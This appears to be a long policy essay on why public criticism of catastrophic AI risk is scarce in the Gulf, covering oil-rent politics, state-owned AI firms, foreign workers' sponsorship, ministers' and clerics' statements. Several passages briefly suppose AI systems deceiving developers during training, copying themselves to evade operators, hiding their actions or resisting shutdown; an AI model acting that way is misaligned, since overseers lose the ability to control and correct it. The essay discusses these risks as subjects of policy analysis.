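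Nimah Mazaheri, a political scientist, tested part of the theory with surveys of citizens in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, which is also an autocracy but has little oil. In the Gulf, people with government jobs usually rated the state's performance well, according to Tufts Now's *A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns* (2023). In Jordan, where state jobs are common but badly paid, people were much more negative about their government. This fits the theory, though people who already approve of the state may also be more likely to seek and get its jobs. Older and better educated Saudis judged their government more harshly. They are probably also more likely to read about the dangers of AI, so the people best placed to criticise the AI programme may be the least content with the government.

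Oil money's effect on organisations matters more for criticism of AI than its effect on opinions. According to *Saudi Arabia* (Hertog, 2007), oil money reached the country before it had any national political groups. The state could therefore build ministries and hand out jobs without negotiating with anyone, and tribal leaders, clerics and merchants came to depend on the state. An early labour movement formed at Aramco in the Eastern Province, the only employer with enough workers in one place, but it had little support elsewhere in the country and the authorities crushed it. This left Saudi society with many personal ties to officials and no large movement that could claim independence from the regime.

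### From oil wells to data centres

Humain's two owners, the Public Investment Fund and Aramco, both answer to the Saudi state. Zalayat (2026) writes in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* that Humain answers directly to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and that the Saudi government wants it to control Saudi AI from end to end, as Aramco controls Saudi oil. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala set up MGX, an AI investment company that aims to manage $100 billion, according to SMEX.

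Private investors are much smaller than state funds. SMEX cites reports that AI start-ups across the Middle East had attracted about $700 million in venture capital by November 2024. An engineer who left a state company to set up an independent AI laboratory in the Gulf would probably have to ask a state fund for money.

The state is also a major customer. Aramco plans to use Humain's services across its industrial operations, as Abdel Azim notes, and Qatar has concentrated on bringing foreign companies' AI into government services. No published figures show what share of the Gulf's AI business comes from the state, and Stargate UAE and Humain also expect foreign customers. Those customers could press for better safety, but probably in contract negotiations rather than in public.

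Research also depends on the state. Abu Dhabi founded MBZUAI and TII, and the Saudi government says it will train 100,000 specialists in AI and related fields by 2030. Zalayat concludes that the knowledge these programmes produce will stay under government control. Researchers know that the state pays for their laboratories and computers, which may discourage them from criticising its programmes even if nobody has told them to keep quiet.

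Rulers also promise that AI will replace oil as the source of the money they distribute. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data." Zalayat argues that Gulf leaders present AI as a way to preserve welfare and subsidies through well-paid jobs and new state revenue. He also sees a military motive, since the United States would have a reason to defend the Gulf if American companies relied on its data centres. A citizen who called for a halt to the data centres could therefore seem to be arguing against future salaries and the country's defence.

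Whether AI will produce rent is less certain. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, Daoud defines rent as income from abroad that takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government, and counts the foreign investments of sovereign funds as a modern form of it. A state-owned data centre with American tenants would come close, because it needs few workers once it is running. Developing models fits this definition less well, because it takes many highly skilled people. Zalayat expects these specialists to strain the old bargain, since employers all over the world want them and they need the state's favours less than a ministry clerk does.

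Humain may also gain private shareholders. It is preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), but has announced no definite timetable or size. Shareholders would have a financial reason to ask about safety, although they may care more about lawsuits and lost contracts than about extinction.

A financial stake in AI does not always keep warnings about it out of the news. Qatar has invested in Anthropic, MGX is an investor alongside OpenAI in the American Stargate project, and Oman's sovereign fund has reportedly bought a stake in Elon Musk's company xAI. Qatari and Omani newspapers still printed warnings from AI researchers and executives in September 2026. But these investments are small parts of very large portfolios, and no ruler has promised to fund public services with the returns.

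### The groups that raise AI risk elsewhere

In the United States and Britain, the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe have come from company staff, academics and non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety. Trade unions and political parties have also taken up AI, but more often out of concern for jobs. Most of these groups exist in some form in the Gulf, but few are free to oppose the state.

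Saudi Arabia's Artificial Intelligence Governance Association and Kuwait's Association of Artificial Intelligence of Things could in principle publish warnings about frontier AI. In July 2025 they agreed to work together on standards, research and responsible development, in line with their countries' national plans, according to ECDHR's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's AI Partnership*. But the history of earlier Saudi associations gives little reason to expect such warnings. In the 2000s the state created official bodies for journalists, human rights and other causes, which attracted little public interest, and suppressed dissident intellectuals' attempts to set up independent ones. Hertog calls this "state corporatism", a system in which the government creates one approved organisation for each interest and keeps the final say. Whether the two AI associations fit this pattern depends on who founded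 and funds them, which ECDHR does not discuss.

Even where the law allows a group to exist, funding is an obstacle. Non-profits that work on catastrophic risk in the United States rely heavily on wealthy donors. The Gulf has plenty of rich families, but many owe their businesses to government contracts and licences. A Saudi contractor who builds data centres, for example, is unlikely to fund research into whether the kingdom should have them. Hertog (2013) found that Gulf business elites had mostly avoided political disputes in recent decades, or had publicly supported rulers who were in trouble.

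Labour organisations exist in parts of the region, and *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) reports that some have begun to speak for citizens who cannot get state jobs. They have even shown solidarity with migrant workers, who compete with those citizens for private-sector jobs. Such organisations might well object to automation, though that would be a very different concern from loss of control over AI.

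**Opposition politicians.** Kuwait's parliament defended the interests of citizens on the state payroll, according to *Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009), and many saw it as an obstacle to private business. It could have delayed a data centre by asking what the project would cost and whom it would employ, but the emir dissolved parliament in 2024. Saudi Arabia's appointed Shura Council gives technocrats a real forum for debating policy, though Hertog found that the regime decided which areas they could discuss.

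**Academics.** At a 2013 meeting organised by Chatham House, a British policy institute, participants worried that much of the knowledge about the Gulf came from outside it. They blamed this partly on local sensitivity to criticism and limits on academic freedom. Gulf universities have grown since then, but they recruit many of their leading AI researchers from abroad. A foreign professor at MBZUAI depends on Abu Dhabi for a salary, computing power and the right to live in the country.

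Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, and Evan Hubinger agreed with him while leading research there. No similar protest by an employee of Humain, G42 or TII appears to be on record. These companies mostly build smaller models than Anthropic does or host other companies' systems, so their staff may be quiet more because they see nothing alarming than because they are afraid.

### Foreign staff have more to lose than a job

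Sponsorship is the traditional legal arrangement for foreigners in the Gulf. Beblawi describes the sponsor, or *kafil*, as a citizen who lends his name to foreigners so that they can practise a trade, in return for a share of what they earn. For salaried staff, the sponsor is normally the employer.

Suppose a Canadian engineer works for Humain in Riyadh, where her children go to school. She comes to believe the company is giving AI agents too much access to industrial systems. If she says so in public and the company dismisses her, she could lose her income and her right to stay at once. The family might have to leave within months, and her husband would have to give up his job too.

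Foreign engineers in California can face a similar problem if their visas depend on their employers, but they can look for work at a competitor that has no connection with the company they leave. In Riyadh, the same government controls Humain, issues its foreign engineers' residence permits and would hear their complaints. Permits that did not depend on the employer would help, but the state could still cancel them.

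Top researchers have some bargaining power, however. Zalayat writes that the Gulf states have to import AI experts because they have so few of their own, which leaves the industry vulnerable if those experts leave in a crisis. A company that had spent a year recruiting the engineer might listen to her in private. If it did not, she could take a job in London without explaining why. Leaving quietly would be much less risky for her than protesting publicly, but the public would not learn about her concerns.

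Residence permits also cannot explain why former employees stay silent, since someone who has left G42 and lives in Toronto no longer needs one from Abu Dhabi. Emirati speech law can apply to writers abroad, and a former employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement or want to work in the Gulf again. But if many former employees had seen something alarming, we might expect at least one to say so.

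Citizens who work for these companies have a more secure right to live in the country than their foreign colleagues, though governments can revoke citizenship. But citizens who want to stay near their families may have fewer employers to choose from than foreigners willing to move anywhere.

### Critics abroad mostly fear surveillance

The most detailed criticism of Gulf AI comes from outside the Gulf. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, traced who owns and funds the programmes because it thinks the danger depends largely on who controls the technology. It points out that Gulf governments have used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against activists and journalists, and fears that AI will make such surveillance cheaper and harder to notice. One of its examples is Oyoon, a Dubai police programme that connects cameras across the city to software that recognises faces and number plates.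 The target was 300,000 cameras by 2023.

SMEX does not oppose Gulf AI altogether. It argues that local models could understand Arabic dialects better than American ones, which often lead social media companies to remove harmless posts. It comes closest to frontier AI when it discusses MGX's investment in Stargate, though its concern there is misuse rather than loss of control. It warns that the investment might give Gulf governments influence over how developers train the most widely used models, which could then omit criticism of the state.

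ECDHR, a human rights group in Brussels, similarly argues that Saudi Arabia's AI rules are mostly non-binding, so officials could use AI to violate people's rights without breaking any domestic law. *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (Toukan, 2025), published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, warns that weak regulation could help Gulf governments suppress dissent. It mentions the unpredictability of new AI systems only in the last paragraph, as an additional reason to consider stricter rules.

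Zalayat is an analyst at an Israeli security institute who worries that Israel will lose its technological lead. His list of dangers includes an investment bubble, water shortages, internal repression and Qatari propaganda, but not an AI system that escapes control.

Rights groups have good reasons to focus on surveillance. It already has identifiable victims in the Gulf, such as the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul, whose phone was infected with Pegasus shortly before her arrest. No comparable case exists for loss of control over AI. Rights groups also have lawyers and investigators who can document spyware, but they may have nobody who can judge whether a model is likely to deceive its operators.

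Some of their demands would also be useful to someone who feared a catastrophe. An independent regulator with the power to inspect Humain could ask about emergency shutdown as well as facial recognition. But rules written only to prevent surveillance could miss the main danger, because an inspector might approve a system that keeps no personal data but has permission to change its own safeguards.

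### Oil money has not always bought silence

Oil income has not always kept Saudis from opposing the state. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, argues that how rulers spend oil money matters more than the money itself. Because rulers favour some groups over others, their spending can create opponents and even give them the means to organise. People in Shia towns in the oil-producing east rioted in 1979 and 1980 after years of oppression and neglect, and the state began to develop the province only afterwards. In 1995, residents of the south-west held a kind of sit-in during prayers at a mosque after the state reportedly confiscated large areas of tribal land.

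Businessmen also protested, though more quietly. When falling oil prices forced the Saudi government to restructure the economy in the 1980s, business owners and officials from the same families and region worked together against its plans. They used the state-created chambers of commerce to debate princes' interference in business, the legal system and even the school curriculum. An approved association can therefore become a place for criticism if its members share a strong enough interest.

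Generous payments have also failed to end protest in Kuwait. From 2011 the government gave each citizen about $3,572 in cash and free food for more than a year, but calls for political change continued, according to MERIP (2014). Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending in March 2011, when protests seemed likely, and stayed fairly calm. But *Saudi Arabia's Regional Reaction*, published in The Nation, gives fear of the regime's coercive power as the most important reason for the calm.

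Scholars also disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies had failed to separate the effect of oil from other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over long periods and, in a summary by Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that resource extraction does not make democracy less likely. *The Big Oil Change* re-examined the same data and found that they might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. It attributes this change to governments in developing countries taking control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. This happened in the Gulf too, so the paper supports the theory that oil hinders democracy there. But both studies are about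 changes of political system, and newspapers can debate AI without such a change.

The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that scholars have described energy subsidies as payment for public acceptance of autocratic rule, and that in theory this bargain might collapse if rulers stopped paying. Several Gulf states have since introduced a value-added tax, and the UAE has taxed company profits at 9% since 2023, but citizens have not gained a parliament in return. This is only a mild test of the theory, because Gulf taxes still bring in less than 5% of GDP, compared with about 25% in advanced economies, according to Daoud.

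State jobs are also becoming harder to get. In *Reforms or deforms* (2025), Emirati citizens told researchers they were anxious about shrinking benefits and being pushed into insecure private work. Some fear they will trade places with foreigners. Hertog (2025) links the exclusion of young citizens from government jobs to unrest in the region since the late 2000s. He concludes that rentier-state theory needs revising because these excluded citizens now form a social class with its own interests.

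In most of these cases, people objected to losing something or to missing out on what others received. Catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, threatens everyone at some uncertain time and takes nothing from any particular group today. If citizens do start to criticise Humain or G42, they will probably begin with jobs, or with the electricity and desalinated water that data centres consume. Oil wealth may matter mainly because it has left the Gulf with few independent organisations that could campaign against a danger before it harms anyone.

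Universities could produce critics even though the state funds them. During the 1980s economic crisis, the Saudi government kept funding its Islamic universities while cutting other programmes, because it wanted religious support. According to Okruhlik, those universities became the centre of early opposition to the ruling family, since they had intellectuals, libraries, computers and fax machines. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, is very different, with many foreign students and no comparable religious authority, but it also brings together people who understand a subject well enough to disagree with the government about it.

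## How do Gulf governments answer fears about AI?

Most of the official answers on record come from the UAE, chiefly from its minister for AI, Omar Al Olama. He has warned of a "big catastrophe" from AI, but he opposes slowing down. He usually places the danger outside the UAE's programme, for example in timid governments, foreign companies or the weapons of the great powers.

### Delay as the greater danger

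On 28 November 2023, at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama compared overregulating AI to the Ottoman ban on the printing press (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In his account, Sultan Selim I heard three objections to the press. Calligraphers said it would take their jobs. Religious scholars said people would print false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers did not know what printing would do, so they proposed to ban it, see what happened to other societies and then reconsider. "The Middle East banned it for 200 years," Al Olama said. Hetzner dates the decision to 1515 and links it to the empire's decline as a centre of learning.

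Al Olama compared the first objection to fears about AI and jobs, and the second to fears about misinformation. The story likens anyone who urges caution to a calligrapher protecting a trade, or to an adviser whose prudence sets his country back two centuries. It doesn't address extinction, because nobody at the sultan's court thought a printing press might kill people.

Al Olama still wanted governments to train officials to regulate AI well, and to retrain workers or let older ones retire early. His story is a reasonable reply to people who would ban AI to save jobs. It is misleading only when someone uses it against warnings about losing control of AI.

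Earlier, in May 2023, the UAE's AI minister had sounded much more alarmed. He called for a global coalition to police AI with "the same level of rigour" used to watch for countries that enrich uranium to weapons grade, according to The National's *UAE AI minister calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023). He added that even the best safeguards at home would not protect Emiratis if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain.

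On 11 October 2023, Omar Sultan Al Olama told the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI that waiting 20 years to govern AI would be too late, according to *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023). He also called governing AI "impossible", because a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model. He preferred to regulate each use of the technology, a position also described in Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. By November he was worried that fear might be playing too big a role in public discussion, according to Al-Monitor's *Fear shouldn't overtake rationality* (2023).

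These positions are partly compatible. A government can act early without imposing bans, and rules for each use make sense for cars and medical software. But such rules do not fit the comparison with uranium, because nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment itself, long before anyone uses the material. Regulators who oversee only uses would check a chatbot once a hospital adopted it, and could miss a model that deceived its developers during training.

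In October 2024 he again told a conference in Dubai that governments must not wait for AI "to get out of hand". *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024) reports that he also said it was the media's job to keep the subject in public discussion so that governments would act. His main example was social media, where governments had been slow to tackle the effects on politics and mental health. Even so, a minister's public request for more coverage of AI's dangers makes it harder to believe that the authorities regard the whole subject as forbidden.

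Omar Al Olama shifted his emphasis back towards speed in 2025. Opening a government retreat during Dubai AI Week, he said the UAE would focus on accelerating AI instead of getting caught up in the debate between regulation and innovation, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. At the BRIDGE Summit later that year, he warned that hesitant industries and nations could fall behind, according to *UAE an exceptional model in developing AI policies, says Omar Al Olama* (2025).

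### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Historians dispute whether the ban at the centre of the story happened. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) argues that there is no good evidence for it. Nobody has found a copy of a decree by Selim I, and the claim goes back to European writers such as the Frenchman André Thevet, who described the decree in 1584, almost 70 years after the sultan supposedly issued it.

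The claim that the Middle East had no printing for 200 years is also wrong as stated. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Only printing in Arabic script by and for Muslims came late. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam who worked for the Ottoman state, received permission for such a press in 1727, on condition that he did not print religious books.

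Other scholars still think rulers held printing back. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin noted that the Ottomans adopted gunpowder weapons quickly but took almost three centuries to permit printing in Turkish. They argued that this was because guns strengthened the sultan, whereas cheap books threatened the religious authorities who helped to legitimise his rule.

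If Schwartz is right, the delay had other main causes, perhaps low demand for printed books or a large manuscript trade that already served readers well. In that case, lifting restrictions on AI would not guarantee that a country benefits from it. If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the story supports Al Olama's warning about regulation, but it also suggests that rulers welcome technologies that strengthen them. Neither account shows that the calligraphers' lobbying produced a 200-year ban.

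### "Ignore the doomerists"

On 10 November 2023, eight days after the Bletchley summit ended, The National published an essay by Eric Xing, a computer scientist who was then president of MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi. *Ignore the doomerists* (Xing, 2023) rejected the fear of extinction altogether. Xing accused people who raise that fear of panicking the public and governments, as he thought they had at Bletchley.

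Xing argued that nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change have done visible damage, while hostile AI exists only in films. In his view, forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate from a few years of rapid growth, although physical laws and energy supplies limit every technology. A cyclist might keep getting faster, first through training and then with a motor, he wrote, but nobody would conclude that the bicycle will eventually fly. He argued that a chatbot would likewise need several scientific breakthroughs to become a superintelligence that could exterminate people, and that such breakthroughs are "likely impossible".

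He also thought people would have many chances to intervene, because AI works mainly in the digital world. He pointed out that human management led to the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He also saw a commercial motive in the proposed rules, which he believed would protect big technology companies' profits from free, open-source models.

The World Economic Forum's *The RenAIssance* is a version of the same essay, much of it word for word. It argues more bluntly that a rush to regulate would benefit big technology companies and hurt start-ups and open-source developers. It ends with a note that the views are the author's alone. The essay was not government policy, and earlier that month the UAE had signed the declaration of the summit that Xing was criticising.

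The bicycle comparison is a fair objection to anyone who treats a rising curve as proof of superintelligence. But Xing did not predict where progress would stop, and AI might become dangerous well before it reached any physical limit, just as a bicycle that cannot fly may still go fast enough to kill a pedestrian. Since he wrote, the tasks that agents can handle alone have been getting rapidly longer, and models have started to contribute to their own improvement. Both trends could still slow down, but they make it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

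His point about human checks is also weaker now, because people can remove those checks by delegating more work to AI. The UAE plans to bring AI agents into half of its government operations within two years. His Chernobyl example works against him, because if bad management can turn a reactor into a disaster, it could presumably do the same with an AI system.

The claim about commercial motives is plausible, since large companies can afford compliance staff and small ones often cannot, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. Abu Dhabi also had its own interest, because TII was already publishing the weights of its Falcon models.

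Xing's essay is local opinion on the danger in general (level 2), and it is more detailed than anything in the minister's speeches. However, some of the arguments he attacks are weak. He mocks scenarios from an Oxford Union debate in which plants emit poison gas and a machine drains the Sun of energy, but he does not discuss the simpler possibility that an AI agent with ordinary hacking skills might copy itself and evade its operators.

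### Access for "the many"

Al Olama made a different argument on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where he represented the UAE's president. He said AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to keep it from becoming tyrannical, according to The National. He called for technological infrastructure across the world and an independent judiciary that would help institutions like the UN shape AI's future. He also asked delegates to be cautiously optimistic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* interprets this tyranny as a few companies or countries gaining too much economic and technological power.

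Shortly before the meeting, a UN scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Al Olama's argument was about who has AI systems, whereas the panel was concerned with what those systems might do.

Unequal access to AI is a serious concern, and not only in the Gulf. The need to bridge "AI divides" was a recurring theme among the 163 delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Costa Rica's science minister told the meeting that 2.2 billion people lack basic internet access. The argument about unequal access also covers one possible route to catastrophe, because a small group that controlled the most powerful AI could do lasting harm.

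But wider access can make other routes to catastrophe more likely. If a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, offering it to ten more countries would be fairer but also more dangerous. The argument for wider access is much stronger for translation software or tools that help doctors read X-rays, which carry little risk of that kind. A government that relied on this argument would still need to decide which systems are safe to share.

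The UAE is also an unusual country to speak for the many. It leads the world in AI adoption, according to a Microsoft estimate cited by The National, and the campus planned in Abu Dhabi would give it more computing power than most countries can expect to have. It also stands to profit if more countries want infrastructure outside the United States and China. None of this makes the argument wrong, but an official from Costa Rica may have counted the UAE among the few.

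The state news agency's account, which Al Bayan printed in Arabic, is more promotional and mentions neither tyranny nor an independent judiciary. In it, Al Olama calls on the world to govern the impact of AI instead of the technology, and to look beyond individual models. The account also includes the plan to use agents in half of government operations, and what he described as the world's first AI-supported system for drafting laws.

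### After the September warnings

On 8 October 2026, less than a month after Amodei called for a slowdown, Al Olama told the American broadcaster CNBC that the UAE would not slow down on AI. According to Al Bayan, he thought the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards extreme pessimism. Discussing the recent leaks and security breaches involving AI laboratories, he said people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems could do. He accepted that AI carried risks but ruled out doomsday scenarios.

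The article gives no reason for ruling them out, so it does little to counter Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Al Olama observed that AI companies call themselves "labs", which makes them sound like non-profits working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He wanted the debate to focus on holding them accountable rather than on whether the technology is dangerous.

Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, might well agree with the first part. The second part is harder to defend, because regulators need some idea of the danger before they can decide what a company must test, insure or avoid building. Holding a company liable afterwards would also do little good if the harm were catastrophic.

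Al Olama then said the UAE was the only country with such precise regulations, and that they prevent AI from escaping control or spreading misinformation and do not obstruct innovation. This comes close to level 3, since he was assuring the public that national rules deal with control. But the article names no law, test or regulator, so the assurance cannot be checked. He may also have meant control in the everyday sense of preventing misuse.

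In January, another Emirati official, cabinet secretary-general Maryam Al Hammadi, had made a similar promise about the use of AI in making regulations. She told an audience in Davos that AI might inform decisions but that responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Her principle is good, but it leaves open how officials would keep authority over an AI agent that hid what it was doing.

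Six days after the CNBC interview, Al Olama did speak of catastrophe, in connection with weapons. He said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, according to *'Minimise catastrophes'* (Christou, 2026). In October 2023, he had said that AI-powered drones could work well for armies but would be "a big issue" if they went wrong.

The table shows how the danger and the proposed remedy changed from one statement to another.

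| Date | Danger Al Olama stressed | Who he thought should act |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI that goes wrong abroad and harms Emiratis | A global coalition |
| October 2023 | A "big catastrophe" if rules come too late | Governments, by regulating uses |
| November 2023 | Overregulation | Governments with better-trained officials |
| October 2024 | AI getting "out of hand", as social media did | Governments, with pressure from the media |
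| July 2026 | AI in the hands of a few | The UN and an independent judiciary |
| 8 October 2026 | Excessive pessimism; companies that escape responsibility | AI companies, under accountability rules |
| 14 October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | The major powers |

He acknowledges a wide range of dangers, and some of the remedies would also bind his own government. But he does not name an Emirati project as a possible source of catastrophe in any of these statements. By the autumn of 2026, he was placing most of the responsibility on foreign companies and armies.

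The great powers have the largest arsenals, so asking them to move first on weapons is reasonable, but they may take a long time to act. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations on autonomous weapons by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Weapons are also difficult to treat as a separate problem. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told delegates in Geneva in March 2025 that the line between civilian and military technology was becoming vague and that almost everything now had both uses, according to The National's *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (2025). If he is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out many of the systems that could do serious harm, including general-purpose models running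 in commercial data centres.

### Saudi and Qatari officials

No Saudi or Qatari minister appears to have answered the September warnings as directly as Al Olama did. Both countries were due to take part in the UN dialogue in July, and Qatar used the occasion to launch a Global Alliance for AI Ethics, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The alliance might one day address loss of control, but its name is not evidence that it already does. The best-known Saudi statements, such as the finance minister's promise to export data in place of oil, are about the income AI will bring.

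The difference may reflect officials' jobs more than their beliefs. Al Olama often speaks at international conferences, where journalists ask him about the latest warnings. Saudi Arabia divides AI work among SDAIA, Humain and several ministries. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the printing-press story as the view of all six governments.

### What a latecomer would lose by slowing down

Al Olama's argument against slowing AI development is strongest if the UAE would be slowing down alone. American and Chinese companies build the leading models. If Abu Dhabi stopped work on its AI campus, OpenAI could look for land and electricity elsewhere, and the global danger might hardly change. Nearly all the losses would fall on the UAE, including customers, specialists and part of the income that its rulers hope will replace oil, while any benefit would be shared by the whole world.

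This reasoning supports an international agreement at least as well as it supports going faster. Al Olama made this point in May 2023, arguing that no country could protect itself through its own rules alone. The reasoning also weakens as the Gulf's data centres grow. A country that hosts a large share of the world's AI computing power could insist on safety conditions for the models that run there, and companies would find it harder to go elsewhere.

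The printing analogy also confuses using a technology with developing it further. The Ottomans were slow to adopt the printing press, which Europeans had already used for decades. The slowdown Amodei proposed would not stop an Emirati hospital from using existing models. The UAE could support slower development of frontier models and still adopt AI faster than its neighbours.

Two further differences matter if AI might escape human control. First, starting late with printing harmed the Ottomans, but they could reverse that decision, and did, whereas people might not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI. Second, the Ottomans could have watched other societies, as the advisers proposed, and learned whether printing was harmful at no risk to themselves. A country that stayed out of AI would still be at risk, because a system that escaped in California could reach computers in Dubai within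 seconds. Joining the AI race would be a poor defence too.

Al Olama's earlier comparison to uranium fits the problem better, and the UAE has direct experience with nuclear technology. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium on its own soil. It accepted international inspections, bought reactors from South Korea and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from them. As a latecomer to nuclear power, the UAE accepted strict limits on the most dangerous part of the technology and still got most of the benefits. Repeating this with AI would be harder, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model would resist being switched off.

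## How do religious authorities in the Gulf speak of AI?

Religious authorities in the Gulf mostly treat AI as a blessing that Muslims should use well. They warn against laziness, dishonesty, lost privacy and insults to religion, but have said little about AI causing mass death or escaping human control. Some concepts in Islamic law would support a case for caution, and belief in God's decree did not stop Saudi clerics from backing drastic precautions against Covid-19. But the state appoints or funds most of the scholars who could make that case, so they are unlikely to criticise their own countries' AI programmes.

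### Who speaks for Islam

Saudi Arabia's highest religious body is the Council of Senior Scholars. The king appoints its members, and a 2010 royal order largely reserved public fatwas, or opinions on Islamic law, for them. In September 2026 the council's secretary-general, Fahd al-Majid, said the council strengthened "intellectual security", protected national unity and countered extremism, according to the Saudi daily Okaz. He also mentioned keeping up with new issues, which could include AI.

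The UAE has two main religious bodies. The Council for Fatwa, led by the Mauritanian-born scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, issues religious opinions. In July 2026 it told Muslims to seek fatwas only from official national institutions and warned them against social media and anonymous accounts, as Ata reported in *Seeking a fatwa?* (2026). The General Authority of Islamic Affairs, Endowments and Zakat sets the Friday sermon. In April 2026 it gave every mosque in the country the same sermon, "Whoever betrays our nation is not one of us", according to Gulf News' *Mosques to deliver unified message underscoring nation loyalty*. Its 2025 consultation, *Proposed Titles for Friday Sermons*, invited titles that reflected "present-day challenges". A resident could have suggested one about losing control of AI, but officials would have decided whether to use it.

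Two international bodies are also based in Saudi Arabia. The Muslim World League in Mecca, which the kingdom has long financed, runs interfaith events and has its own council of jurists. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah brings together experts in *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states. It held its 2025 session in Doha under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2025). The academy's resolutions influence scholars but don't bind governments.

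Official religious bodies do not guide everyone in the Gulf. Many Shia Muslims in Bahrain, Kuwait and eastern Saudi Arabia follow senior clerics in Iraq or Iran, and many foreign residents are not Muslim.

### Five statements on AI

In January 2023 Muslim and Jewish leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft, IBM and others had signed at the Vatican's invitation in 2020. Abdallah bin Bayyah sent a video instead of signing in person, and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, secretary general of his Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed at the Vatican. The forum's patron is the UAE's foreign minister, according to Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023).

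In the video, bin Bayyah said that laws must prevent harm to individuals and societies, and that development did not excuse a harmful pursuit of wealth. In their joint statement, the participants called voluntary regulation "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress", according to USCCB's *North Star* (2023), a Catholic News Service report. Ten months later, the UAE's AI minister warned against overregulation.

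An Israeli rabbi, Eliezer Simcha Weisz, came closest to describing a loss of control. He spoke of an "existential danger" to humanity if human creativity lost its moral guidance. He also told the story of the golem, a clay giant that escaped and ran amok after people made it to defend their community.

The next major text was a charter that ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim countries for education, science and culture, launched in Riyadh in September 2024 with SDAIA, the Saudi AI authority. Fifty-three ICESCO members approved it the following March, according to the published version, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026). Its principles include human control over AI systems and "precautionary prudence", according to ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024).

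Both principles could apply to catastrophic risk. ICESCO's listed inspirations include the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", but ICESCO's summary of its own principles does not mention such risks. Its director-general was more worried that Muslim countries would receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA agreed to put the charter into practice, according to ICESCO (2025).

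The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up AI at its Doha session in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits the development and use of AI by default, subject to six conditions. Two of these are that AI must bring benefit and prevent harm, and that it must not threaten "individual, societal, or national security". A model designed to help terrorists make a pathogen would plainly fail both. It is less clear how the conditions apply to a useful model with a small chance of causing a disaster, because the academy did not say how likely a harm must be to rule a model out, or who should decide. It also recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality, meaning rights and duties of its own.

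In October 2025 bin Bayyah told a seminar in Dubai that AI must not become "intelligence without conscience" and that technology without a moral compass could turn into a means of destruction. He wanted human values, especially wisdom, to be part of AI systems, according to Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025). This is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, but nobody knows how to do it reliably, and the report of the speech does not mention this problem.

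The statement with the largest audience was probably the UAE's Friday sermon of 5 December 2025, *The Blessing of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It tells worshippers to learn about AI, teach it to their children and check its output. It also quotes the Quranic verse on obeying "those in authority among you", credits the country's leaders with turning AI into a blessing, and calls thanking them "our duty".

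| Statement | Dangers named | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call event, January 2023 | Harm to people and societies; greed in the name of development | International regulation, transparency |
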